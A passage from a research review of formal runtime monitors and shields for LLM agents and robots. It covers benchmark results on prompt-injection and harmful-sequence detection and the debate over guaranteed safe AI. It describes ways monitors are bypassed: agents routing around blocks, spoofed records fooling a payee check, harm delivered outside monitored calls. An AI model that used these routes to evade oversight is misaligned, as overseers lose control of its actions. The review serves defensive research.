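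In 17 further retail tasks, the customer asked for something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the request in 29% of these tasks without a safeguard and in none with Agent-C. However, checking increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes another τ-bench experiment with a much worse outcome. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The survey calls this loss the "verifier tax". Agent-C's results show that the loss isn't inevitable. Agent-C may avoid it by blocking every breach of its rules and helping the model find a permitted call, but differences in models or in what counted as unsafe could also explain the gap. Dantas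 and colleagues note that the verifier tax finding rests on one study and needs independent replication.

### Contracts and other kinds of rule

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write each rule as a contract, which has an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must provide while the assumption holds. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid refund limits, and the guarantee may be that the agent stays within them. In one of their examples, the agent may issue refunds only after an approval and only up to $42. The monitor, ContrAgent, blocks a refund of $50 even if the approval has arrived.

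ContrAgent checks a contract's assumptions and guarantees separately, blocks events that permanently break either one, and reports which one failed. A monitor that checked only the whole formula "assumptions → guarantees" would let the agent do anything once an assumption had failed. ContrAgent also looks for contracts that contradict each other before it uses them.

During operation, ContrAgent keeps a formula for what each contract still requires and updates it after every event, without calling a solver. This took about 0.16 milliseconds per call in one test. Its reports of violations are sound but sometimes late. A contract may become impossible to satisfy before the updated formula simplifies to "false", so the call that made it impossible may have run before ContrAgent reports the violation. ContrAgent grew out of open-source software from Sponsio Labs, a company where two of the paper's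 three authors work.

Xiao and colleagues also describe three earlier systems. AgentSpec runs a rule when a given event triggers it. VeriGuard has a language model write the policy as code, then formally verifies the code before use. ProbGuard learns a model of the agent's behaviour, estimates the risk of a future violation and intervenes when the risk reaches a threshold.

| System | Who writes the rule | When it is checked | What is proved |
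|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | a developer, or a language model working from the policy | while the model writes each call | each permitted call keeps the recorded trace compliant |
| ContrAgent | a person, or a language model with human review | before each call, or on a finished trace | live checking and replay agree on safety rules if the assumption held |
| AgentSpec | a developer | when a trigger event occurs | no guarantee that the whole trace complies, according to Kamath and colleagues |
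| VeriGuard | a language model | the code before use, then actions during operation | the code meets its formal contract |
| ProbGuard | a designer sets the threshold, and the agent model is learned | during operation, before a predicted violation | nothing certain about a single run |

VeriGuard's proof rules out programming errors in the policy code, but the contract that the code implements may still misstate the policy. ProbGuard can warn earlier than the exact monitors, but it depends on a learned model, just as a probabilistic shield depends on its estimates of how people move.

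Dantas and colleagues' survey classifies eight of its 38 studies as runtime checking and only one as probabilistic. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, most of which rest on one or two studies in narrow domains. A repeated search in September 2026 found ten eligible papers that the survey's first search had missed.

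### Formal monitors on recorded runs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested formal rules without running an agent. They took traces that other researchers had published and fed them to MonPoly, an existing monitor whose temporal logic can compare data values and measure time. Most of the traces came from three benchmarks:

- AgentDojo measures whether an agent keeps to its user's task when the material it reads contains instructions from somebody else.
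- STAC measures whether an agent carries out a series of calls that look harmless one by one but do harm together.
- R-Judge measures whether an evaluator can distinguish unsafe records of agent behaviour from safe ones.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules of the form "no risky action without an earlier approval". They cover deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out and operating devices. A program assigned each tool to one of these classes of action by looking for keywords in the tool's name.

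| Recorded runs | Number | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, agent followed the foreign instruction | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, harmful series | 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe | 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe | 270 | 16.3% |

The false alarms came from missing information, not from the monitor's logic. MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof, and an independently developed monitor all flagged the same 347 STAC series. An AgentDojo user sends one message and cannot approve anything after that, so the rule "no risky action without approval" flagged every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword list would have produced the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, which often require moving money, the rules flagged 97.4% of the harmful runs and 79.2% of the ordinary ones.

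A more specific rule did better by flagging a transfer only if the payee had not appeared earlier in the account's records. It reduced false alarms in banking from 44% under the general rule on money to 24%, though detection also fell from 79.2% to 70%. These false-alarm rates come from only 25 ordinary runs, but the specific rule also removed 75 false alarms in 700 ordinary runs by a range of models. It cannot add any, because it flags a subset of what the general rule flags.

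Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs, from 22 models. Their contracts reduced the share of runs in which the agent followed the foreign instruction from 18% to 5.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. However, they took the list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A company that deploys an assistant has no such list for the tasks its users will think of, so the false-alarm rate would probably be higher in real use.

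An offline replay cannot show what an agent would have done after a block. The agent might have asked for approval, given up or reached the same result another way, as the agents in the verifier-tax experiment did. Kekatos and colleagues therefore treat false alarms only as a rough indication of how many tasks a monitor would disrupt. Preventing harm also depends on when a rule fires. In 52.4% of the harmful AgentDojo runs, a rule fired before the last harmful call, which would have left time to intervene. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, so the monitor would have had to block the call itself.

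### Exact rules and a second model's judgement

A language model can also act as the monitor, reading the policy and the agent's proposed call and deciding whether the call is acceptable. Supporters of exact rules object that such a monitor may give different verdicts on the same trace, and that nobody can prove its verdict correct. The argument for using one is that many policies concern meaning. A rule against misleading customers doesn't correspond to any particular tool call, and about 29% of STAC cases involve harm in the content of text, which rules about tools and their order cannot assess.

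Xiao and colleagues compared the approaches on SOPBench, which measures whether agents follow a company's operating procedures. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out.

| Safeguard | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure included in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
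| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The judge prevented as many forbidden tasks as the contracts did but also blocked most permitted ones. When the agent ran on a weaker model, putting the procedure in its prompt gave only 45% safety, while ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98%. These results support using exact rules where the policy consists of explicit conditions and thresholds, as SOPBench's procedures do. They are weaker evidence of how well judges could perform in general. DynaGuard, the judge in Agent-C's experiments, was a small 8-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might block fewer permitted calls.

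The two teams got very different results with formal rules on R-Judge. Kekatos and colleagues attributed their low detection rate to records that are unsafe because of what the text means, and concluded that the benchmark marks the limit of what such monitors can do. ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Its contracts came from the benchmark's own list of risks, and its conditions can search text for patterns. The low rate in the first study is therefore probably due more to its five general rules than to a limit of formal rules, although contracts written for one benchmark may do worse elsewhere. ContrAgent also did better than GPT-4o as a judge, but worse than a judge that could consult a memory of earlier cases.

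The disagreement is therefore mostly about policies between the two extremes. An exact rule works better for a refund limit, while only a judge can assess whether an answer is misleading. For a rule such as "no refund unless the customer agreed", a designer can have a judge decide whether the customer agreed and an exact monitor check that the agreement came before the refund. The verdict can still be wrong if the judge is wrong about the agreement.

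### Translating the policy

A proof about a rule is of little use if the rule doesn't express the policy. Dantas and colleagues call translating policies into formal rules the field's bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models correctly translated 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. PDDL describes tasks rather than rules for monitors, so these figures don't measure how often models would mistranslate a refund rule.

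Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's rules from the retail policy. With these rules, an agent complied in every ordinary task and completed as many tasks as it did with the handwritten rules. They did not report the same test for forbidden requests, where a missing rule would do the most damage. In ContrAgent, a language model fills in templates from a fixed list of conditions, and the system translates the resulting formula back into English so that a person can check it.

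People make translation errors too. The retail policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues present a formula that accepts the original method or any payment identifier containing "gift_card", and call it a faithful translation. The formula does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so that part of the policy is enforced only if the refund tool makes those checks.

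They also warn that combining "before" rules can forbid more than intended. Suppose a shop wants the agent to verify the customer and then look up the order before any refund. Writing this as two rules, "look up before refunding" and "verify before looking up", also forbids looking up an order for an unverified customer in conversations that never involve a refund.

Even a faithful translation can produce misleading statistics. Xiao and colleagues scored recorded runs on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, by outcome and by compliance with 37 policy rules. Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but on each of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. The main reason was a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which it broke in nearly all successful runs. Excluding this rule raised the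 share of tasks with four correct and compliant attempts from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

### Facts and actions the monitor does not see

Correct rules can still be incomplete. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs, their contracts caught 75.1% of them. Correcting the most influential fact that the monitor read from the traces raised this only to 75.4%. They conclude that the contracts missed the rest because no rule covered those cases.

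In other traces, the labels were wrong. Kekatos and colleagues first counted any tool with "ack" (for "acknowledge") in its name as an approval, which mislabeled tools for the messaging service Slack. After they corrected this and a similar error, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

A monitor may also rely on facts that an outsider supplied. The rule about known payees uses earlier records in the trace, but some text in the trace comes from strangers. In a test, text that looked like an account record made the monitor accept an unknown payee in 94% of the banking runs it had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then required the payee to appear in the result of a lookup the agent itself had made. This stopped every case in the test without changing detection or false alarms, though it would not help if someone had compromised the lookup tool.

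Agent-C's guarantee also depends on no other process changing the tools' data. In a real shop, many agents and employees work at once, so two of them could each check that an order has not been refunded and then both refund it.

An agent can also cause harm without using the monitored interface. Among the AgentDojo cases that ContrAgent missed, 82% contained no harmful tool call. In some, the agent followed the foreign instruction in its written reply. Such cases violate the previous section's mediation condition, that every relevant event must pass through the monitor. The designer can treat replies to the customer as events too, but then needs a way to assess what they mean.

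If a tool moves a robot, a check before the call is not enough, because the surroundings can change during the movement. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) added continuous monitoring and recovery to such checks. In simulation, these additions reduced how often a robot carried on unsafely after a change in conditions, from 100% to 22.2% of cases. The remaining cases would need a shield with a physical model of people.

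### What the rules assume about people

The refund monitor also relies on a human model when it treats a customer as "verified". In τ-bench's retail policy, an agent verifies customers by their email address or by their name and postcode, so anyone who knows these details passes. The theorem guarantees only that a successful lookup came before the refund. The shop has to assume that the person typing is the customer, just as the corridor shield assumes that nobody runs. If a relative or a stranger enters the customer's email address, containment fails even though the trace still complies with the rule.

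Confirmations require a similar assumption. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed, which records in the trace that the customer has agreed. The agent calls this tool itself, so if it mistakes "that sounds reasonable, but let me check" for a yes, the trace contains a confirmation the customer never gave, and Agent-C allows the next call.

A customer may also genuinely consent to less than the agent does. For example, a customer who agrees to "change the flight" may not know about the fee. Kekatos and colleagues propose limiting each approval to an exact payee and amount. They also show with invented logs that MonPoly can enforce an expiry time, such as 24 hours for consent to export data. These measures ensure that the approval matches the action, but not that the customer understood the action.

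Monitors also treat a request in the user's message as coming from the user. ContrAgent, for instance, treats a recipient's address as untrusted if it comes from a tool's output and the user has not mentioned it. If a user pastes a long letter into the chat without reading it to the end, every address in the letter counts as mentioned by the user.

How often agents ask for confirmation depends on the setting. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the agent changed the data in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench conversations, but before the harmful step in only 0.6% of STAC series. The τ-bench customers were language models following a script, so we cannot tell from these recordings how often real customers would understand what they were agreeing to.

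## Whether real people stay within the assumed limits

A shield's proof covers only people who behave as the human model allows. Similarly, a monitor can enforce a refund rule perfectly and the refund can still go to the wrong person. Researchers disagree about how useful such a proof is, as part of a wider dispute over whether formal methods can make AI systems safe. For robots and vehicles that operate around people, measurements of human behaviour could settle much of this disagreement.

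### The dispute over proofs about a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems in critical roles should carry a quantitative guarantee with three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model. A shield has the same components on a small scale, and its model of people is part of the world model.

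They first argue that testers can miss a serious fault. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

They don't claim that anyone can predict people, because they think an interpretable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They instead use a nondeterministic model, which gives a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning them probabilities. The verifier checks the specification against every behaviour in the set. This applies the containment argument to AI in general.

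Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes the fullest case against the proposal. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but the proof ruled out only programming errors. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software, so even a perfect proof would leave about 80% of the risk. He considers self-driving vehicles the best test of the wider claim, because lives depend on them and companies have invested heavily. Developers verify parts of the onboard models, but no vehicle comes with a guarantee that it will not crash.

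In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort examining specific threats directly.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, replies to both. It accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 can be true without giving the temperature. A model made of such claims can support a proof if it allows everything the real system does. The paper also proposes a runtime monitor that detects when observations deviate from the model, and a conservative backup policy that then takes over.

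For machines working near people, this reply answers part of Dickson's argument. He doubts that anyone could get strong guarantees about interactions with people without precisely modelling human bodies and minds. But a robot that only has to stop in time needs only a limit on the person's speed. Dickson also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. The robot arm that verifies each movement only as far as the next standstill shows that a short guarantee can be enough if the machine continually renews it.

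Hatfield-Dodds's objection is harder to answer. An engineer can build a heater that cannot exceed 50 degrees, but has no such control over how fast visitors move. The designer must either raise the assumed limit to a speed that no person reaches, and give up the extra space this requires, or choose a lower limit, such as 2 m/s, and find out how often people exceed it. With the lower limit, the model has indeed moved the problem, but to a few numbers that anyone can inspect and measure.

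Two further arguments for the proposal apply less well to a hospital corridor. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI systems can become capable enough to endanger humanity through complicated and reliable plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must also be possible. However, a safety guarantee has to cover even what people rarely do, and a plan can succeed with a model of only their usual behavior. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, argues in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones whose safety is provable. A hospital can choose its robot, doors and corridor width to make a proof possible, but it can't choose its visitors that way.

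The proponents' recent plans give little new evidence about people. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which grew out of the same ideas. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme no longer aims narrowly at controlling physical machines. His leading idea for a first demonstration is a formally verified firewall. He attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the faster feedback in information technology, not to the sceptics' objections. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, puts cybersecurity first and mentions "robotics in human environments" only in a list of example domains.

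Ammann also comes close to Hatfield-Dodds's point when she writes that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to audit carefully. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and describes them as still hard to build.

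### A model that is sometimes wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.0001, the bound is 99% for 100 steps but only about 37% for 10,000 steps. It is pessimistic because it counts every error in the model as a violation, although most departures from a human model harm nobody. To use the bound, the designer needs a value for ε, which for people has to come from observation.

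### Recorded pedestrians

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) tests predicted reachable sets on recordings of pedestrians' positions, velocities and accelerations at a large signalised intersection in Tianjin, China. The researchers computed the sets from one part of the data and tested them on the rest, so the limits came from how people moved at this intersection, not from a safety standard. They made separate sets for pedestrians who turn left, turn right, go straight or do not cross.

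State inclusion accuracy is the share of times that the pedestrian's true future state lies in the predicted set. The remainder is the share of departures, but a designer can't use it as the ε of a shield in another place, or even at the same intersection.

The researchers dropped some recordings so that each type of movement was equally common. This makes the comparison between types fair, but it changes how often each occurs in the data. If the sets fit people who go straight better than people who turn, the score on balanced data will differ from the score in real traffic.

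They also sorted the recordings partly by where each pedestrian went later. A robot at the kerb doesn't have this information yet. If it predicts that someone will go straight and they turn left, it uses the wrong set, and the person can leave that set while walking normally.

Finally, the measure counts moments, but a hospital cares about how many encounters include a moment outside the set. Suppose a set contains the person at 99% of moments, and each encounter has 50 moments. The share of encounters with a moment outside the set could then be as low as 1%, if those moments fill whole encounters, or as high as 50%, if each falls in a different encounter.

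*Pedestrian Motion Prediction Using Transformer-based Behavior Clustering and Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses the same kind of measure but groups similar movements with a neural network, and compares the resulting sets with those of three other methods. It illustrates the comparison with three scenes, in which a pedestrian crosses legally, crosses illegally or doesn't cross. The learned groups gave the most accurate and least conservative set for the illegal crossing, while hand-labelled groups did best for the legal one.

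The illegal crossing matters most for a shield, because a model that assumes people obey the signals would leave it out. But three scenes show what the sets look like, not how often people leave them. A small set is an advantage only if it still contains the person. A set covering the whole intersection would always do so but would make every car wait, while a tighter set lets traffic flow but is more likely to miss unexpected movements. Comparing two methods therefore requires both the size of their sets and how often people leave them.

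### Recorded drivers

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) needs different measurements. When one car follows another, RSS assumes only that the driver in front will brake no harder than a limit, m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the value of m to regulators, so their proof doesn't show how many drivers brake harder than that.

Ordinary traffic recordings are poor evidence of whether drivers stay within the assumed limits. Drivers rarely brake as hard as they can, so a million gentle stops might include none harder than m and still reveal little about what happens when a child runs into the road. We need to estimate how often the car ahead exceeds m in emergency stops, which requires recordings of many emergencies. The answer also depends on the vehicles, since better brakes and tyres raise the deceleration that a frightened driver can reach.

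For a human driver behind or opposite the robot car, the most important values are the response time and the gentlest braking, which depend on the driver's attention as well as on the car. In the earlier highway example, a driver who takes two seconds to respond instead of one would need a gap of 91 m instead of 56.5 m. To measure response time, a study would have to record when the danger became visible and when the driver began to brake, which positions and speeds alone do not show.

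The 18 people who drove against the shield that assumes reasonable care were racing on a screen with a keyboard, so the experiment does not measure how often drivers on a real road depart from that assumption.

### One departure in 10,000 encounters

Suppose one visitor in 10,000 in the hospital corridor exceeds the assumed speed. A robot that has 500 encounters a day would meet such a visitor once every 20 days on average. In a hospital group with 100 such robots, the assumption would fail about five times a day, even though it holds in 99.99% of encounters.

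Establishing a rate this low takes a lot of data. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. For 95% confidence, it would need about three million miles without a failure. By the same calculation, the hospital would need about 30,000 encounters, or 60 days of records, without a departure to be 95% confident that the rate is at most one in 10,000.

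A departure does not always lead to a collision, because the visitor may run away from the robot or start running while the robot is still far enough away to stop. If one departure in 50 leads to a collision, the robot collides with somebody once in 500,000 encounters, or about once every 2.7 years. To confirm this rate from collisions alone, the hospital would need about 1.5 million encounters without one, or more than eight years of operation.

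Departures are therefore much quicker to count than collisions, but counting them doesn't give the factor of 50. The hospital can estimate that factor without waiting for injuries by recording the robot's speed and the gap at the moment of each departure, then calculating whether the robot could still have stopped if the visitor had kept coming at the observed speed. If the robot needs a gap of 2.15 m to stop in time, a visitor who starts running 4 m away has left the model harmlessly, but a departure at 1.5 m counts as dangerous even if the visitor happened to turn aside.

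The calculation also shows whether changing the assumed limit would help. If most dangerous departures are at 2.2 m/s, raising the limit from 2 to 2.5 m/s would cover them and require only a little extra space. A modest increase would not be enough if most of them come from people sprinting.

### When people react to the robot

These rates may change as people adapt to the robot. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, which would make earlier safety records invalid. They don't estimate the size of this effect. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues more generally that people and robots adapt to each other and that trust shifts over time, so fixed thresholds are not enough for long-term interaction. That argument is partly about whether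 people feel safe rather than whether they stay inside a reachable set.

The hospital robot could itself change how visitors behave. If it always stops early, regular visitors may learn that they can step in front of it. If it stops late, some may hurry to get past. Both reactions change the share of people who exceed a limit or move in ways a predictor rates as unlikely.

Worst-case shields are the least affected when people change their behaviour. A shield that allows for every movement up to a certain speed also allows for every reaction to the robot up to that speed. Nondeterministic models of people have the same advantage. A change in habits matters to such a shield only if it makes people exceed the limit more often. Guarantees estimated from data depend more on people's habits staying the same, because their percentages describe the people in the recordings.

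### Two policies, two populations

Suppose the hospital first uses a cautious policy, under which the robot stops whenever a visitor comes within 4 m. The hospital records 19 encounters and measures how far each visitor ended up from the predicted position. The largest error is 0.4 m. If the encounters are exchangeable, conformal prediction gives a margin of 0.4 m that covers the next visitor with probability at least 95%, because the next error has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the other 19.

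The hospital now retrains the robot, and under the new policy it keeps moving until a visitor is 2 m away. Four in five visitors walk on as before, but one in five hurries to get past and ends up 0.8 m from the predicted position. The next error therefore has at least a 20% chance of being the largest of the 20. The other 19 errors arose under the old policy, so the ranks are no longer equally likely, and the margin now fails at least four times as often as the designer intended.

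More recordings under the cautious policy would not help, because nobody in them hurries past an assertive robot. A better predictor would help only if it had learned how people respond to the new policy.

The margin is part of the policy. If the designer raises it to 0.8 m, the robot keeps a larger distance, and visitors may react to that as well. A valid margin has to cover the errors that occur when people face a robot using that margin. Repeated calibration may settle on such a value, but the conformal theorem does not guarantee this.

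### Bounding the shift

Gonzales and colleagues allow for a shift by adding a term β to their bound, but retraining can change β suddenly. If a policy update raises β to 0.2, then with their risk level of 0.01 and a 99% guarantee, the theorem's extra margin rises from 1 to (0.01 + 0.2)/0.01 = 21. In the earlier example of a robot 3 m from a person, the rule would then require the distance to grow at more than 2 m/s, so the robot would have to back away from a person standing still.

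They also give recent data more weight, so that the calibration follows changes in behaviour. Each newer observation multiplies the weight of every older one by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. Even with endless data, the total weight plus one cannot exceed 1/(1 − ρ). Their formula reserves a share of the bound for the unknown next case, so the smallest expected loss that the method can certify is

B · (1 − ρ),

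where B is the largest possible loss. With B = 1, a limit of 0.01 requires ρ to be at least 0.99, which spreads the weight over roughly the last 100 observations. With ρ = 0.9 the calibration adapts ten times faster but cannot certify anything below 0.1. A designer who wants a tight bound has to accept a slow reaction to change.

Weighting cannot help right after a policy update either, because even the most recent data then come from the old policy. The framework of Gonzales and colleagues would also allow a human model that takes the robot's actions as input. Such a model could anticipate some reactions to a new policy, but they trained their experimental model on pedestrians with no robot present.

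### Recalibrating during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gonzales and colleagues describe as related work, adjusts the margin after every observation and does not assume that behaviour stays the same. In a simple version for a 5% miss rate, the robot widens the margin by 9.5 cm after each encounter in which the visitor ended up outside it, and narrows it by 0.5 cm after every other encounter.

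One miss widens the margin as much as 19 successes narrow it, so the margin stays level only if 5% of encounters are misses. If no error exceeds 1 m, the margin can never grow beyond about 1.1 m, and 1,000 encounters can include at most 60 misses, however visitors react to the robot. That limit is the intended 50 misses plus the roughly 11 it takes to widen the margin from zero to its maximum, with the total rounded down.

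However, the guarantee covers only a long-run average. Gonzales and colleagues object to a related method for this reason, since people near a robot need protection at every moment. Eleven misses could come in a row after a change of policy, or all 60 could involve children. The robot also learns only by making mistakes near people, so it needs a backup action that keeps a miss from becoming a collision.

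The designer can instead collect a fresh calibration set after each policy update. A 95% margin takes 19 encounters, but a 99.99% margin takes 9,999, or 20 days at 500 encounters a day. If the hospital retrains the robot every week, it gets 3,500 encounters per policy, enough for a margin of at most about 99.97%. Until the set is complete, the robot must rely on another safeguard, such as a worst-case speed limit. Visitors may also still be getting used to the new policy during the first week, in which case that week's errors are not exchangeable with those of the sixth month.

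### What a field test would have to record

A decisive test would take place where the robot works, under the policy that the hospital intends to use, with the limits of the human model fixed beforehand. If the designers choose the limits after seeing the data, they can always find values that nobody exceeded. For each encounter, the test would record:

- the version of the policy, and roughly how often the visitor has met the robot before;
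- every departure from the human model, with its size and the gap and speeds at that moment;
- every intervention by the shield, with the action that the agent had proposed;
- the outcome, including contacts, near misses and visitors who had to jump aside.

Sensors independent of the robot should measure departures from the assumed limits, because if the robot's own camera misses a person, its log will also omit any departure by that person. The record should also include interventions, because they change the outcome. An encounter without a collision is weak evidence for the human model if the robot stopped 5 m away, and a sudden stop may make a visitor do something unusual.

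Recording departures and outcomes together also shows which part of a guarantee failed.

| | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Person stayed within the model | what the theorem predicts | a fault in the sensors, timing, software or model of the robot |
| Person departed from the model | the spare distance was enough, or luck | the human model left out a behaviour that matters |

Without the record of departures, an accident in the top right cell looks the same as one in the bottom right, although the first needs an engineer and the second needs a different assumption about people. A count of accidents misses the bottom left cell completely.

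To measure how people react, the hospital could choose one of two policies at random each week and compare how often people depart from the model under each. If one visitor in 10,000 departs under the cautious policy and three in 10,000 do under the assertive one, the hospital would need about 78,000 encounters with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 500 encounters a day, that is about five months per policy. Regular visitors would meet both policies and might carry habits from one week into the next, so a group with several hospitals would do better to assign one policy to each building, with enough buildings to average out the differences between them.

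## What caution costs the task and the learner

A designer could avoid many of these measurements by widening the human model to cover almost everything people do, but the robot may then be unable to do its task. In the hospital corridor, the shield that allowed for running visitors kept the robot in its bay permanently. Elsewhere, how much caution limits the robot depends on how crowded the place is and how the robot plans and learns.

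### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem. A robot predicts where each nearby person might go and looks for a path that avoids all of these places. In a dense enough crowd, the predicted positions fill the space and no path forward looks safe. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive movements, although a usable path typically exists.

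Worst-case reachable sets quickly fill a crowded floor. Suppose people stand one metre apart on a square grid, and each may move in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s. No point on the floor is more than 0.71 m from the nearest person, so after 0.44 s someone could have reached any point. The robot in the earlier stopping example needs 0.6 s to stop from 1 m/s. A shield that requires a verified stop would therefore never let it move at that speed in this crowd, even if the robot took up no space.

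Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that predicting each person more precisely is a sufficient remedy only when the crowd is sparse. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, they block its way even if it knows each person's path exactly. The robot has to go around the whole group, although they would have let it through. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

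### Counting on people to make room

Trautman's solution builds on the observation that people get through crowds by cooperating, each making a little room for the others. His planner predicts the paths of the robot and the people jointly, and gives more weight to combinations in which they all avoid one another. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also describes such a joint model as a prerequisite for navigating dense crowds.

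Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs in a university cafeteria at peak hours. At nearly one person per square metre, the best version of his planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A third planner, which only reacted to obstacles, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

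These results suggest that a cautious prediction can make a robot less safe as well as slower by causing abrupt detours. They don't show that a worst-case shield would be unsafe in a cafeteria, since it would have stopped the robot instead of rerouting it.

Relying on people to make room brings back an assumption much like the one that people take reasonable care, but a patient on crutches or a nurse pushing a bed may be unable to step aside. If a shield treats cooperation as certain, containment fails as soon as somebody stands still.

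The designer can instead build the expectation that people will make room into the planner but not the shield. If nobody does, the shield stops the robot, which loses only time. This helps only where the shield still permits some movement, and in the crowd with one-metre spacing it permits none at normal speed.

A robot can also avoid the crowd, though a narrow corridor may leave no room to go around. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) predict pedestrians' paths, mark the zone where the robot could freeze or get in people's way, and steer the robot around it. They report more than 80% less freezing in difficult scenes than with earlier methods.

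A coarse model also limits what a designer can prove about reaching the goal. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), the theorem for specifications that only forbid things still holds if the model over-approximates the real transitions, but the theorem for specifications that also require reaching a goal does not. Suppose the corridor model gives anything on the track a chance of moving away, but somebody has parked a bed there. The robot stays safe but may wait forever for the bed to move.

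### Planning with the shield in mind

A shield reduces a robot's performance more when the planner doesn't account for it. Such a planner chooses an efficient path as if the shield could not override it. When the shield brakes hard, the robot loses both the efficient path and the time spent braking.

Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, therefore include the shield in the planning problem. Their planner minimises the expected total cost

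E [ Σ ℓ(xₖ, uₖ) ], subject to uₖ = shield(xₖ, πₖ(xₖ, bₖ)).

Here xₖ is the joint state of the robot and the person at step k, bₖ is the robot's belief about the person, πₖ is the planned policy, and ℓ is the cost of a step. The action uₖ is what the robot would carry out after the shield has checked the plan, so the total includes the cost of any interventions the plan would trigger.

Suppose the hospital robot can save 2 seconds by passing close to a visitor, but there is a 30% chance that the visitor drifts towards it and triggers a 10-second stop. A planner that ignores the shield passes close, while one that accounts for it calculates an expected loss of 3 seconds against a saving of 2 and keeps farther away. If the chance of a stop were only 10%, passing close would be the better plan.

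The planner also takes into account that the robot will soon know more about the person. In one simulation, the car stayed behind a driver who was moving to the right lane and overtook once there was room.

An exact solution would take too long to compute, so Hu and colleagues consider a tree of at most 70 possible future situations, which takes about 60 milliseconds. They favour branches that differ from one another, since different interventions lead to different paths. The approximation can make a plan less efficient but not less safe, because the unchanged worst-case shield checks every action.

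The planner, SHARP, was tested in simulations of highway overtaking and of an intersection, with 50 recorded paths of human drivers in each. The baseline used the same shield and predictions, and had a penalty for getting too close, but did not anticipate the shield's interventions. Compared with the baseline, SHARP reduced the total cost by at least 16% on average across the test scenarios, and its shield intervened less often in the overtaking scenario. SHARP also outperformed the baseline when a simulated driver reacted to the robot, although it assumed that people don't react.

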